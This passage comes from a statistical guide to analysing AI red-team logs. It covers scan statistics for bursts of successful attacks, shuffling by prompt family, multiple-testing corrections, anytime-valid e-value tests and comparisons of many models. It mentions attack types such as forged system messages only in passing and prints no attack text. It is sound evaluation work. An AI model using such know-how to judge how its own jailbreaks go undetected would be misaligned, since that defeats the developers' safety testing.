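With eight hits and a threshold of four, b is 70 × 0.07⁴ × 0.93⁴ = 0.001257, and G is 0.001336. The formula gives

(57.14 − 9) × 0.001257 + 2 × 0.001336 = 0.0605 + 0.0027 = 0.063.

As the window slides, its count rises to four when the front edge reaches a hit and exactly three others are already inside. On average, this happens (k/w − k) × b = 0.0668 times in a random record. Adding the 0.0013 chance that the first window already has four hits gives 0.068.

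That slightly overstates the probability, because the count can fall to three and rise to four again within one burst, so the burst is counted twice. Wallenstein and Neff's formula corrects for this. If k equals N, the count can't reach k a second time, and both calculations give the exact probability that all N hits fall within one window, which is N × wᴺ⁻¹ − (N − 1) × wᴺ.

The 6.3% applies to a test known to have produced eight hits. Wallenstein and Neff's approximation also works when the total number of hits varies by chance, as it does for a developer who has to choose an alarm threshold before the test starts.

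### Why alarms come in groups

In a random record with eight hits, the expected number of alarms from the 94 daily windows is 0.126. This is the same calculation as the Bonferroni bound, but an expected number of alarms is different from the probability of getting any. Neighbouring windows share most of their days, so alarms tend to come in unbroken runs, an effect called *clumping*. The expected number of alarms equals the expected number of runs times the average length of a run:

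0.126 = 0.0544 × 2.31.

A random record therefore has at most a 5.4% chance of producing an alarm on this daily schedule. Treating the 94 windows as independent would give 11.8%. Sliding the window continuously gives 6.3%, because it catches some bursts that a window starting only once a day misses. *Corrected Discrete Approximations for the Conditional and Unconditional Distributions* (2016) corrects the same kind of stepwise scan to approximate a continuous one.

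Huffer and Lin (1995), in *Approximating the Distribution of the Scan Statistic Using Moments*, describe why this works. Windows close together are strongly dependent, but windows far apart are nearly independent, so the groups occur at roughly random times even though the alarms within them don't. If groups are rare, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of at least one is 1 minus e to the power of minus the expected number. In this example, that is 1 − e^(−0.0544), or 5.3%. (Huffer and Lin use the word "clump" for a single set of hits that is close enough together, where other statisticians use it for the whole group.)

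A long run still suggests that the hits were close together, but it doesn't mean that there were more of them. Four hits on one day set off seven daily windows, while four hits that only just fit into seven days set off one. A monitor can treat each run as one incident and list its hits, so that a reader can see how close together they were and check whether they came from more than one underlying failure.

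### Windows of different lengths

An analyst rarely knows in advance how long a burst will last. With eight random hits in 100 days, the same formula gives a 5.8% chance of at least three hits within two days, 6.3% for at least four within seven days and 5.5% for at least five within 14 days. An analyst who would report a burst under any of these three rules could have up to a 17.6% chance of finding one in random data.

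The statistician Martin Kulldorff developed a method that compares windows of all lengths on one scale. As Han, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Using Gini coefficient to determining optimal cluster reporting sizes*, explain, each window gets a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better the data fit two separate rates, one inside the window and one outside, than a single rate throughout. If C is the total number of hits, c is the number in the window and n is the number expected there, the ratio is

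(c/n)ᶜ × ((C − c)/(C − n))ᶜ⁻ᶜ′,

where c′ is c, so the second exponent is the number of hits outside the window written as C − c. An analyst looking for bursts considers only windows in which c is greater than n.

In public health, the expected number of cases depends on how many people live in an area. For a red-team log, the natural equivalent is the number of attempts. *The use of the temporal scan statistic to detect methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus* applies the scan statistic to hospital infections with a similar denominator, the number of days patients spent on each ward.

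If the 100-day test consists of 1,000 attempts spread evenly at ten a day, a seven-day window has 70 attempts, and the expected number of hits in it is 8 × 70/1,000 = 0.56. Four hits in that window give a likelihood ratio of (4/0.56)⁴ × (4/7.44)⁴, or about 217. But if the testers made 400 of the 1,000 attempts that week, the expected number would be 3.2 and the ratio only 1.2, so the same four hits would be almost no evidence of a change.

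The method also finds the most suitable window length. If attempts are spread evenly and all four hits fall on two consecutive days, the two-day window has an expected count of 0.16 and a ratio of about 26,000. This ratio is higher than those of all six seven-day windows that contain the two days, so the analyst reports a two-day burst.

A ratio of 217 doesn't mean that the odds against chance are 217 to one, because the analyst has picked the highest ratio from a large number of windows. A 100-day log has 5,050 possible windows that start and end on whole days. To find out how high the largest ratio gets by chance, the analyst uses a *Monte Carlo* test:

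1. Find the largest ratio in the real log.
2. Shuffle the hits among the attempts, and search all the windows again for the largest ratio.
3. Repeat this many times, usually 999.
4. Rank the real result among all the results, with the largest first.

The p-value is the real log's rank divided by the total number of logs, real and shuffled. If 29 of 999 shuffled logs have a larger ratio than the real log, the real log ranks 30th out of 1,000, and the p-value is 0.03. Every shuffled log goes through the same search as the real log, so the p-value accounts for all the overlapping windows without further correction.

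### Giving long windows a fair chance

Using one threshold for every window length makes a scan much better at finding short bursts than long ones. Walther (2022), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, explains that a record of length n contains about n/w separate windows of length w, so short windows have many more independent chances to look extreme. If each window's excess is measured in standard errors, the largest excess in random data among windows of length w is typically close to √(2 log(n/w)), where log is the natural logarithm.

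For a 100-day log, this comes to about 3.0 for one-day windows, 2.3 for seven-day windows and 1.7 for 25-day windows. These figures assume large samples and data that follow a bell curve, so they are only a rough guide for small counts. Still, the short windows set the threshold for all windows at around 3. A month of slightly raised failure rates has to pass that threshold too, although random 25-day windows rarely come close to it. A developer could therefore easily miss a small, lasting loss of safety after an update.

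A simple correction is to subtract √(2 log(n/w)) from each window's score before comparing windows. In theory, the scan then detects bursts almost as well as if the right window length were known in advance. With realistic amounts of data, however, Walther reports that the subtraction overcorrects and makes the scan poor at finding very short bursts.

The *blocked scan* is a better choice for hit counts because it doesn't assume the data follow a bell curve. It groups windows of similar length into blocks and gives each block a share of the permitted false alarms. For a 100-day log with windows of up to 50 days, the blocks could be 1 day, 2–3 days, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–50. The shares are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the total is 5%, a simple version would give the shortest windows 2.0% and the longest 0.3%. The long windows get a smaller share, but they are compared only with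 other windows in their own block. The analyst finds each block's threshold by shuffling, as before.

### Choosing which clusters to report

A scan of a log with one real burst will usually find many significant windows, because any window that covers most of the burst will have a high ratio. Han and colleagues note that disease maps can produce thousands of overlapping significant clusters. Kulldorff's free program SaTScan, which health departments use to look for outbreaks, has several options for shortening the list of clusters.

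SaTScan's standard *hierarchical* option reports the window with the highest ratio first, then the strongest window that doesn't overlap any already reported, and so on. *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan*, by Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues, describes how New York City's health department has used the program daily since 2014. The department uses a looser setting that lets clusters overlap as long as the centre of one doesn't lie inside another, so that two outbreaks close together can both appear. The default is safer for counting bursts in a red-team log, but the looser setting is better when it's important not to miss one.

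SaTScan compares each secondary cluster with the largest ratio from every shuffled data set, so a weaker cluster has to be significant on its own. A very strong first burst can hide a second one, because it raises the overall hit rate and therefore the number of hits expected everywhere else. The hospital study dealt with this by removing each cluster it found and scanning the remaining data again.

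Hierarchical reporting can also merge separate clusters into one large one. Han and colleagues scanned lung cancer deaths among American women in 2006. When they limited each reported cluster to 2% of the population, they found 16 clusters, with death rates between 1.18 and 2.81 times the rate elsewhere. With a 50% limit, they found a small cluster in the north-west and a large one that contained 47% of the population and had a death rate only 1.2 times the rate elsewhere. Both results were statistically significant, but the second is hardly useful for deciding where to act.

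Their solution is to choose the set of clusters with the highest *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth and which here measures how unevenly hits are spread over attempts. If all the clusters in a set have the same hit rate, the coefficient equals their share of hits minus their share of attempts. Suppose two bad weeks contain 50% of the hits and 10% of the attempts, and a longer period that includes both contains 60% of the hits and 40% of the attempts. The two weeks score 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if their hit rates are equal, and the longer period scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the analyst should report the two weeks instead of the longer period.

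The analyst also has to choose the longest window to search. SaTScan's default is 50% of the population. CDC/ATSDR's *Spatial Cluster Detection Tutorial using SaTScan* (2025) calls this too large for many purposes and says users typically choose 10% to 25%. Levin-Rector and colleagues prefer 50% for a single city because it requires the fewest assumptions about the outbreak. Either can be reasonable, but the analyst must choose before the scan. Running the scan with several limits and keeping the best p-value brings back the multiple-testing problem that the method was meant to solve. Han and colleagues found this mistake in eight of 81 cancer papers from 2015. The analyst can, however, search all lengths up to the limit and report only the shorter clusters, because the p-values still account for the whole search.

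### Scanning a red-team log

Nobody appears to have published a scan of this kind on a red-team log, though such work could exist under another name. Using one here is therefore a proposal, based on methods that work in public health.

Researchers also look for clusters of language-model failures in other ways. *ProbeLLM* (2026), for example, describes a program that searches for a model's errors and groups them. The program found more clusters in models with higher error rates (correlation 0.86), and the paper treats the number of clusters as a sign of how varied the failures are. That may be right, but a model that makes more errors also gives the program more errors to group. A scan would instead test whether hits are more concentrated in one part of the record than chance would explain.

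The first requirement, as for a success rate, is a log of every attempt. Without it, the analyst can't calculate how many hits to expect in a busy week. Levin-Rector and colleagues face the same difficulty when the amount of testing for a disease varies, and recommend using negative tests or the total number of tests.

If attempts are unevenly spread over time, the analyst can also define windows by number of attempts instead of days. A window of 70 consecutive attempts might cover a month when testing is slow, or an afternoon when it is busy. *Peak finding through Scan Statistics* describes a general version of this method for physics, in which the window's width varies so that it always contains the same share of the expected events.

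The second requirement is to shuffle whole families of prompts, keeping each family's hits and misses together. According to *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*, the usual test assumes that each event occurs independently, with a probability proportional to the population of each place. Prompts from the same family violate the independence assumption.

Suppose the testers in the example ran the 20 templates one after another, and B happened to come straight after A. Some window of 20 consecutive attempts would contain 18 of the 24 hits. If the analyst shuffles the 24 hits individually among the 200 attempts, the chance of such a window is less than one in a trillion. But if the analyst shuffles whole templates, A and B are adjacent in one order out of ten, so the p-value is 10%.

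The contrast is even greater with a window of ten attempts. Every possible order of the templates contains a window with template A's ten hits, so the p-value is 1. Template A works, but its success doesn't show whether the system was weaker when the testers ran it.

If prompts from different families are mixed in the log, the analyst can swap complete sets of results between families of the same size without changing the timing of the attempts. A simpler method is to keep only one hit per family, as New York's health department keeps one case per household for diseases that spread easily at home. This prevents one family from creating a burst, but it discards information about how reliably the attack works.

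A scan can also look for a rise in one type of attack. New York's analysts do this for salmonella by scanning strains of the bacterium instead of places on a map. Their method shuffles the dates among the recorded cases while leaving each case's strain unchanged. A red team could do the same with attack types. If forged system messages produced 3% of hits in earlier months but 10% last week, the method might flag them. It needs only the hits, so it can be used on old logs that don't record unsuccessful attempts. But it can't detect a week in which every type of attack became more successful, and forged messages could reach 10% because other attacks stopped working.

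A developer who runs a scan every day needs a stricter threshold than one who runs it once. New York scans for disease clusters daily, and at the usual 5% level it would get about 18 false alarms a year for each disease. Its analysts instead flag only clusters so unusual that chance would produce one at most once in 100 days.

### Combinations of prompt attributes

Some weaknesses appear only when several features of a prompt occur together, such as a request in Welsh for an answer in computer code. *Subset scanning* searches for such combinations. Its windows are sets of prompts with certain features instead of stretches of time, and each set gets a likelihood ratio based on its hits and attempts.

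The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose each prompt has four attributes (language, role, topic and format), with five possible values each. For each attribute, there are 31 ways to choose one or more values, which gives 31⁴ = 923,521 combinations. Many overlap heavily, since adding a rare language to a set may add only a few prompts.

Daniel Neill, a computer scientist who developed fast methods of this kind for disease surveillance, found that if the other attributes stay fixed, the best set of languages always consists of those with the highest ratios of actual to expected hits. The program can therefore rank the five languages by this ratio and check only five sets instead of 31: the top one, the top two and so on. It then does the same for the next attribute and continues until the score stops rising. The search can end at a combination that is good but not the best, so the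 program should repeat it from several random starting points.

The shortcut saves computing time, but it doesn't reduce the number of chances to find a pattern by accident. The analyst still has to repeat the whole search on shuffled data, again keeping families together. In the example test, 20 templates can form 190 pairs. Suppose the testers have recorded enough attributes to single out exactly 40 of those pairs, including A and B. A scan will pick that pair, with its 18 hits in 20 attempts, as the strongest subset. But if the analyst shuffles the templates' results among their descriptions, A's and B's results will land on one of the 40 pairs 40/190 of the time. The p-value is therefore 21%, which is no reason to think the attributes explain the hits.

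Recording more attributes can make this worse. If the attributes could single out every pair, the p-value would be 100%. Testers need more templates to learn which attributes matter, because describing the same 20 in greater detail won't help.

### What else can cause a burst

Even a correct p-value shows only that the hits would be unlikely if the assumptions used for shuffling held. In red-teaming, the testers' actions can violate those assumptions.

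Counting attempts corrects for the amount of effort but not for testers' skill. Suppose the overall success rate is 2%, and testers get six hits in a week with 70 attempts. The expected number is 1.4, so the week looks alarming. But if one skilled tester who succeeds 10% of the time made 50 of the attempts, and testers who succeed 1% of the time made the rest, the expected number is 5.2 and six hits is ordinary. SaTScan can adjust for these differences if the log shows who made each attempt. The adjustment becomes unreliable if a tester was active only during the suspicious week, because the log then provides no way to distinguish that person's skill from a change in the system.

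Adaptive search is harder to deal with because testers' variations on a successful attack produce a burst after almost every discovery, even if the system has had the same weakness for months. Shuffling whole families of related prompts helps if the log shows which prompts came from the first success, but testers often borrow ideas from one another without recording it. The analyst may then have to treat a whole campaign as one family, which can leave too few families for a useful test.

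Developers who want to detect changes in the system can avoid both problems by running a fixed set of prompts every day. The effort is then constant, and nobody adapts the prompts to earlier results. A burst in this set is much better evidence that an update weakened a safeguard. However, prompts in the set will still tend to succeed together, and the set won't reveal new kinds of attack. If the burst appears only in the testers' log, the developer can run the successful prompts on the previous version of the system. If they work equally well on that version, the testers have found an old weakness.

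Finally, an analyst can notice a group of hits, draw a window around it and calculate the probability as if the window had been fixed from the start. In the 100-day example, this gives 0.13% instead of 6.3%, which makes the burst look about 47 times less likely than it is. Choosing the window length, threshold or attributes after seeing the hits has a similar effect, which is hard to correct because the analyst may not remember every alternative they would have accepted.

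Testers can solve this problem by collecting new data. If a scan suggests that requests in Welsh for computer code are unusually successful, they can write new templates with those two features and run them alongside new templates without them. Because they chose the combination before seeing the new results, they can compare the two success rates without adjusting for the earlier search.

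## Testing many categories at once

A tester who checks 20 categories of harm and reports only the worst makes much the same mistake as an analyst who draws a window around a group of hits. Four hits in 20 independent attempts gave a p-value of 0.016 against a claimed success rate of 5%. That p-value is correct if the tester named the category in advance. But if the tester makes 20 attempts in each of 20 categories, and the true rate is 5% in all of them, there is a 27% chance that at least one category will have four or more hits.

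### Which claims need a correction

The claim that a failure exists doesn't need a statistical correction for the number of categories tested. If a model writes working malware once in 10,000 attempts, it can write malware. The claim can still be wrong if the judge made a mistake, so somebody should read the response and try to reproduce it.

The claim that a category is worse than a baseline, such as the previous version of the model, needs a statistical test because chance alone can produce differences. The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the category is no worse than the baseline. If testers treat p-values of 0.05 or less as significant, each test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm. With 20 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm, called the *family-wise error rate*, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

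Whether a claim needs correction also depends on its wording. *Guidelines for Multiple Testing in Impact Evaluations* (2008), written for the US education department's research institute (IES), distinguishes an effect on at least one outcome from an effect on every outcome. A developer's claim that a new version is worse in at least one category needs a correction, because a single false alarm would be enough to support it. A claim that the version is worse in every category doesn't need one, because all the tests have to be significant. Nor does a claim about a single category named in advance.

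IES also separates confirmatory tests, which researchers plan before they see the data, from exploratory ones. Exploratory tests don't need a correction, but their results are only leads for later tests. Researchers can reduce the number of tests by combining related outcomes. For example, a red team with six kinds of fraud could combine them into one category and run one test, counting each response once.

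### Four corrections

Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model in ten categories and gets these p-values, from smallest to largest: 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.014, 0.021, 0.09, 0.2, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.8. Without a correction, the first five would be significant.

*Bonferroni* divides 0.05 by the number of tests and rejects every null hypothesis whose p-value is at or below that threshold. Here the threshold is 0.005, so it rejects two. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% no matter how the tests depend on one another, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of each test's chance of a false alarm.

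*Holm* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here 0.001 and 0.004 are below their thresholds, but 0.012 is above 0.00625, so Holm rejects two hypotheses, as Bonferroni does. Like Bonferroni, Holm works under any dependence between the tests, and it never rejects fewer hypotheses. If the third p-value had been 0.006, Holm would have rejected three and Bonferroni still two.

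*Benjamini–Hochberg* controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the rejected hypotheses. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank i a threshold of i × 0.05/10. Starting with the largest, it looks for the first p-value at or below its threshold, then rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. Here the p-values from 0.8 down to 0.09 are above their thresholds, but the next, 0.021, is below its threshold of 0.025, so the method rejects five hypotheses. It would still have rejected all five if the second-smallest p-value had been 0.011, above its own threshold of 0.010, because the fifth was below its threshold.

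*Benjamini–Yekutieli* follows the same steps but first divides 0.05 by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, which is about 2.93. This makes the thresholds about a third as high, and the procedure rejects only one hypothesis.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
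| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
| Rejected | | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Benjamini–Hochberg gives the same result as no correction here only because so many of the p-values are small. If 0.001 and 0.021 had been the only two below 0.05, it would have rejected only the first.

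In *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg method works if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a high result in a category that hasn't changed must never make high results elsewhere less likely. Categories that share responses, like fraud and privacy, usually meet this condition if each test looks only for an increase. But if evaluators give each response only its most severe label, an extra malware hit can mean one fewer fraud hit, and the condition may fail. The Benjamini–Yekutieli method covers every kind of dependence, but it is often too cautious because it guards against a worst case that Benjamini and Yekutieli call "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice".

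They also show how much the choice of correction matters in a real trial, which compared a breast cancer drug with a placebo on 18 outcomes. The trial's researchers reported six significant benefits without correction. Bonferroni would have left two of these significant, and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

The two error rates also behave differently when several teams test separately. If three policy teams each keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm can be as high as 15%. If each team instead controls the false discovery rate at 5%, the rate for their combined results stays at about 5%, as long as each team runs many tests and some of the effects are real.

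### Using the actual overlap

Bonferroni treats ten copies of one test as ten separate chances of a false alarm. *Westfall–Young resampling* avoids this by measuring how the tests overlap. A developer who has sent the same prompts to an old and a new version of a model could use it as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each category.
2. For each prompt family, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two versions' responses, keeping each response's labels attached.
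3. Recalculate all the p-values and write down the smallest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, and set the threshold so that only 5% of these smallest p-values are at or below it.

If the fraud and privacy categories contain mostly the same responses, they will also rise and fall together in the shuffled data. The second category then adds little to the chance of a false alarm, so the threshold is less strict.

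Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, use grouped tests to explain the gain. Suppose 20 tests form four independent groups, and the five tests in each group always agree. This is equivalent to running four tests, so the best threshold is 1 − 0.95^(1/4), or 0.0127, about five times Bonferroni's 0.0025. They prove that the Westfall–Young threshold approaches the best one as the number of tests grows, if the groups stay small and real effects are rare. In their simulations, the Westfall–Young procedure had 20% to 250% more power to detect real effects than Holm's method, with the largest gains for many highly correlated tests.

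The usual guarantee requires that a real change in one category doesn't affect how the p-values for unchanged categories behave. There must also be enough families for a low p-value to be possible. In the example test, repairing the weakness that templates A and B share would remove 18 of the 24 hits, but only two families would change. With one coin flip for each of these families, there are four possible outcomes, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/4. Rerunning the prompts would quickly show that the repair works on A and B, but the p-value is high because two templates are too few to show that the model has improved on templates in general.

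### One effect under several labels

Duplicate labels cause a different problem for the false discovery rate. Suppose a developer tests 20 labels, five of which describe the same responses, and the new version really is worse on those responses. All five labels have tiny p-values. The next smallest p-value, for an unrelated label, is 0.012. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold at rank six is 6 × 0.05/20 = 0.015, so the unrelated label passes.

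If the developer lists the real effect only once, there are 16 tests and the unrelated label ranks second. Its threshold is then 2 × 0.05/16 = 0.00625, so it fails. The label's data are the same in both cases, and it passed earlier only because the developer counted the real effect five times.

The method's formal guarantee still holds, but it applies to labels. If the other 15 labels have no real effect and their tests are independent, the expected share of false alarms among the rejected labels is 15/20 × 5%, or 3.75%. The expected share among distinct problems, which a reader is more likely to care about, is about 11%, because a single false alarm is one of six rejected labels but one of only two problems.

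The remedy is to merge labels that cover the same responses before testing. This matters especially when each finding has several framework tags, as in the Llama Scout test. If labels overlap only partly, the developer can choose one main test for each group of related labels and treat the others as exploratory.

Extra labels distort the Bonferroni correction in the opposite direction. Testing 20 labels instead of 16 lowers its threshold from 0.0031 to 0.0025, which makes a real problem harder to detect.

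### False discoveries in a scan

Overlapping windows act like duplicate labels, because one burst of hits can make many neighbouring windows significant. *False discovery rate for scanning statistics* (Siegmund, Zhang and Yakir, 2011) therefore counts each cluster of these windows as one discovery, so the false discovery rate is the expected share of reported clusters that are false.

Their estimator, as *Online Score Statistics for Detecting Clustered Change in Network Point Processes* (2022) gives it, is

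ρ/(κ + 1),

where ρ is the expected number of false clusters and κ is the number of clusters found. It assumes that the number of false clusters roughly follows a Poisson distribution and is independent of the number of true ones. The 1 in the denominator comes from the Poisson distribution. If V is the number of false clusters and S the number of true ones, the average of V/(V + S) equals the average of ρ/(V + S + 1).

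Suppose a developer scans 20 categories that share no hits, each with eight hits in 100 days, and looks for seven-day windows with at least four hits. If a new window starts each day, a random record produces 0.0544 clusters on average, so ρ is 20 × 0.0544, or 1.09. If the scan finds nine clusters, the estimated false discovery rate is 1.09/10, or about 11%. If those clusters contain 40 windows, using windows instead of clusters in the formula would lower the estimate to 2.5/41, or about 6%, because real bursts tend to set off more windows than accidental ones.

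In *Continuous testing for Poisson process intensities* (2017), Picard, Reynaud-Bouret and Roquain argue that standard models meet neither assumption. In their simulations, the 2011 method failed to keep the false discovery rate at the chosen level. They propose two alternatives. One controls the family-wise error rate by comparing each window's p-value with the smallest p-values in random data, much like Westfall–Young. The other is a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that weights each result by how long it lasts as the window slides.

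The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, because Picard and colleagues ran it on windows that didn't overlap and measured errors by length of time instead of by cluster. Measuring by length can also mislead a red team. If a scan reports one real burst that lasts 30 days and three false ones that last two days each, three of the four bursts are false, but they make up only 17% of the reported time. Counting clusters is more useful to someone who has to investigate each burst. The weighted method has a firmer mathematical basis, but the proof covers only certain one-sided tests and assumes that hits occur independently, an assumption that related prompts violate.

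When Picard and colleagues scanned the activity of a cockroach's nerve cell, the family-wise method detected a response only while the insect was exposed to a smell. The weighted method also detected two changes after the exposure and one before it. The researchers suggest that the insect may have learned to anticipate the smell, but the early change could also be a false discovery.

Another approach is to test only the peaks. Schwartzman, Gavrilov and Adler (2012), in *Multiple testing of local maxima for detection of peaks in 1D*, smooth the record, calculate a p-value for each local peak and then apply Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg. Each burst usually gets one test instead of dozens. But the method assumes that noise follows a bell curve, which poorly fits a log with only a few hits.

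*A Scan Procedure for Multiple Testing*, by Chen, Ying and Arias-Castro (2018), searches for a range of p-values that contains unusually many results. Despite its title, the procedure doesn't use the results' position in time. It also assumes independent tests, so it doesn't solve the problem of overlapping windows.

### Checking the results more than once

Testers often check the results during a test and stop when they find something significant. If they check five times at equal intervals and use the 5% level each time, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five checks on separate data because each check includes all the data from earlier ones. With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

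*Alpha spending* divides the permitted 5% among the checks in advance. If the developer assigns one percentage point to each of five checks, the p-value threshold is 0.01 at the first and rises to about 0.023 at the fifth. Later thresholds can be higher because some of the random records that would cross them have already crossed an earlier one, and each record can cause only one false alarm. Developers who want to avoid stopping too soon can assign less to the early checks. In the usual version, they need to plan the total amount of data, and they can't add a check just because the latest results look interesting.

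Red teams rarely know in advance when they will stop, so *anytime-valid* tests may suit them better. These tests use an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares the e-value to the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

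For example, a developer might claim that attempts succeed at most 5% of the time, while a tester suspects that the rate is 20%. The tester starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4 after each hit, and multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, after each miss. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 = 1, so the tester can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses for this purpose, the stake then has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check after every attempt and reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

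This freedom reduces the test's power somewhat. Four hits in 20 attempts had an ordinary p-value of 0.016, but the stake ends at 16.4, short of the 20 needed. If the fourth hit came by the 18th attempt, though, the stake would already have passed 20, and the tester could have stopped. The tester also has to bet on a rate reasonably close to the true one. If the true rate is 6%, a tester who bets on 20% will usually lose money and may never detect the difference. This example is almost the same as a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that some methods for clinical trials whose design changes partway through are formally equivalent to tests of this kind.

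*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies e-values to AI testing. Its method lets testers choose new cases based on earlier results and stop at any time, without specifying the groups of cases in advance. The paper describes red-teaming as the extreme form of such testing.

Related prompts are still a problem for anytime-valid tests. The bet is fair only if each attempt has at most a 5% chance of success, given everything that has happened so far. Suppose 5% of templates always work and the rest never do, so the developer's claim is right on average. Ten prompts from a working template would still multiply the stake by 4¹⁰, or more than a million. The tester should bet only once per family of related prompts.

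Testers can also combine e-values for several categories using e-BH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg. With ten categories and a 5% false discovery rate, a tester finds the largest k such that the k highest e-values are all at least 200/k. A single category would need an e-value of at least 200, while five would need at least 40 each. These thresholds are high, but the method works under any dependence between categories.

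### Comparing many models

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as evaluators rank more models. Four models form six pairs, and the 13 models in the prompt-injection competition form 78. The comparisons are also correlated, because each model appears in several pairs and all the models answer the same questions.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time, compared with the 26% expected if the tests were independent. A Bonferroni correction reduced the rate from 19% to 4.2%. A single test for any difference among the four models had a false alarm rate of 5.2%, but it can't show which models differ.

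Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without a correction, and three still did after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. Under a different but equally reasonable statistical model, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

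In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) found a similar problem with a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, an older knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. Chandrahas corrected for all the pairs because the ranking implies a comparison between any two models, even if readers look only at neighbours.

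Without the correction, all three gaps would have been significant, with p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03 when calculated from the published scores. Answers to individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. Comparing the models question by question would probably have given more precise results, and some of the three gaps might then have been significant even after the correction. Red teams that publish results for each prompt let others make this comparison.

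The number of shuffles limits how small any p-value based on shuffling can be. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so Bonferroni can't reject anything at the 0.05 level if there are more than 50 tests. Comparing all 78 pairs in the competition would require at least 1,559 shuffles.

Confidence intervals need to be corrected too. For fewer than 100 questions, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction, which sets the confidence level of each interval so that, if the intervals were independent, all of them would contain their true values 95% of the time. For ten comparisons, each interval has a level of 0.95^(1/10), or about 99.5%, and is roughly 40% wider than an ordinary 95% interval. With 13 models, comparing each one only with a baseline chosen in advance reduces the number of comparisons from 78 to 12, so the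 intervals need less widening.

### Can a correction hide a real danger?

A stricter threshold makes real problems easier to miss. Suppose an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting a certain rise in failures. With Bonferroni, that chance falls to about 50% for ten categories and 25% for 100. In the example with ten p-values, a category with a p-value of 0.012 would not be significant under Bonferroni, even if that category was help with biological weapons.

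A developer could also take advantage of this by adding 90 harmless categories to the ten. The Bonferroni threshold would fall to 0.0005, and even the category with a p-value of 0.001 would no longer be significant. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, adding categories already known to be worse would make it easier for the other categories to reach significance. Evaluators should therefore fix the list of tests before they see the results.

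No single correction suits every use, but false alarms still matter. *QuTE* (2022), a paper on testing in sensor networks, recommends controlling the family-wise error rate when a false discovery would have extremely serious consequences, but considers this too strict for many other uses. A company that publicly accuses a competitor of releasing a less safe model should probably use the strict standard. In a search for dangers before release, a false alarm may lead to only a few days of retesting, while a miss could lead to serious harm.

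Developers can also divide the 5% unequally. They could give biological weapons a threshold of 0.0275 and each of the other nine categories 0.0025. The thresholds still add up to 0.05, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%. A p-value of 0.012 for biological weapons would now be significant, but a p-value of 0.004 in another category no longer would be. Developers must choose the thresholds in advance, since otherwise they could give the largest one to whichever category had a low p-value.

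If the developer can collect more data, a better solution is to screen the categories with a loose threshold and then retest the ones that are flagged. With a threshold of 0.1, six of the ten categories would go on to the second stage. If none of the ten had become worse, an average of one would go through by chance. The developer would then write new prompts for the six categories and apply Bonferroni to the new results alone, with a threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The second test needs enough prompts to detect a rise that would matter, because otherwise it could miss a real danger that the first stage had flagged.

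## Scoring dangerous capabilities with overlapping tests

A developer who wants to know whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons usually runs several tests and has to reach one verdict. The tests often measure much the same skill. In these tests, a hit means the model succeeded at the task, so a high score suggests the model is more dangerous.

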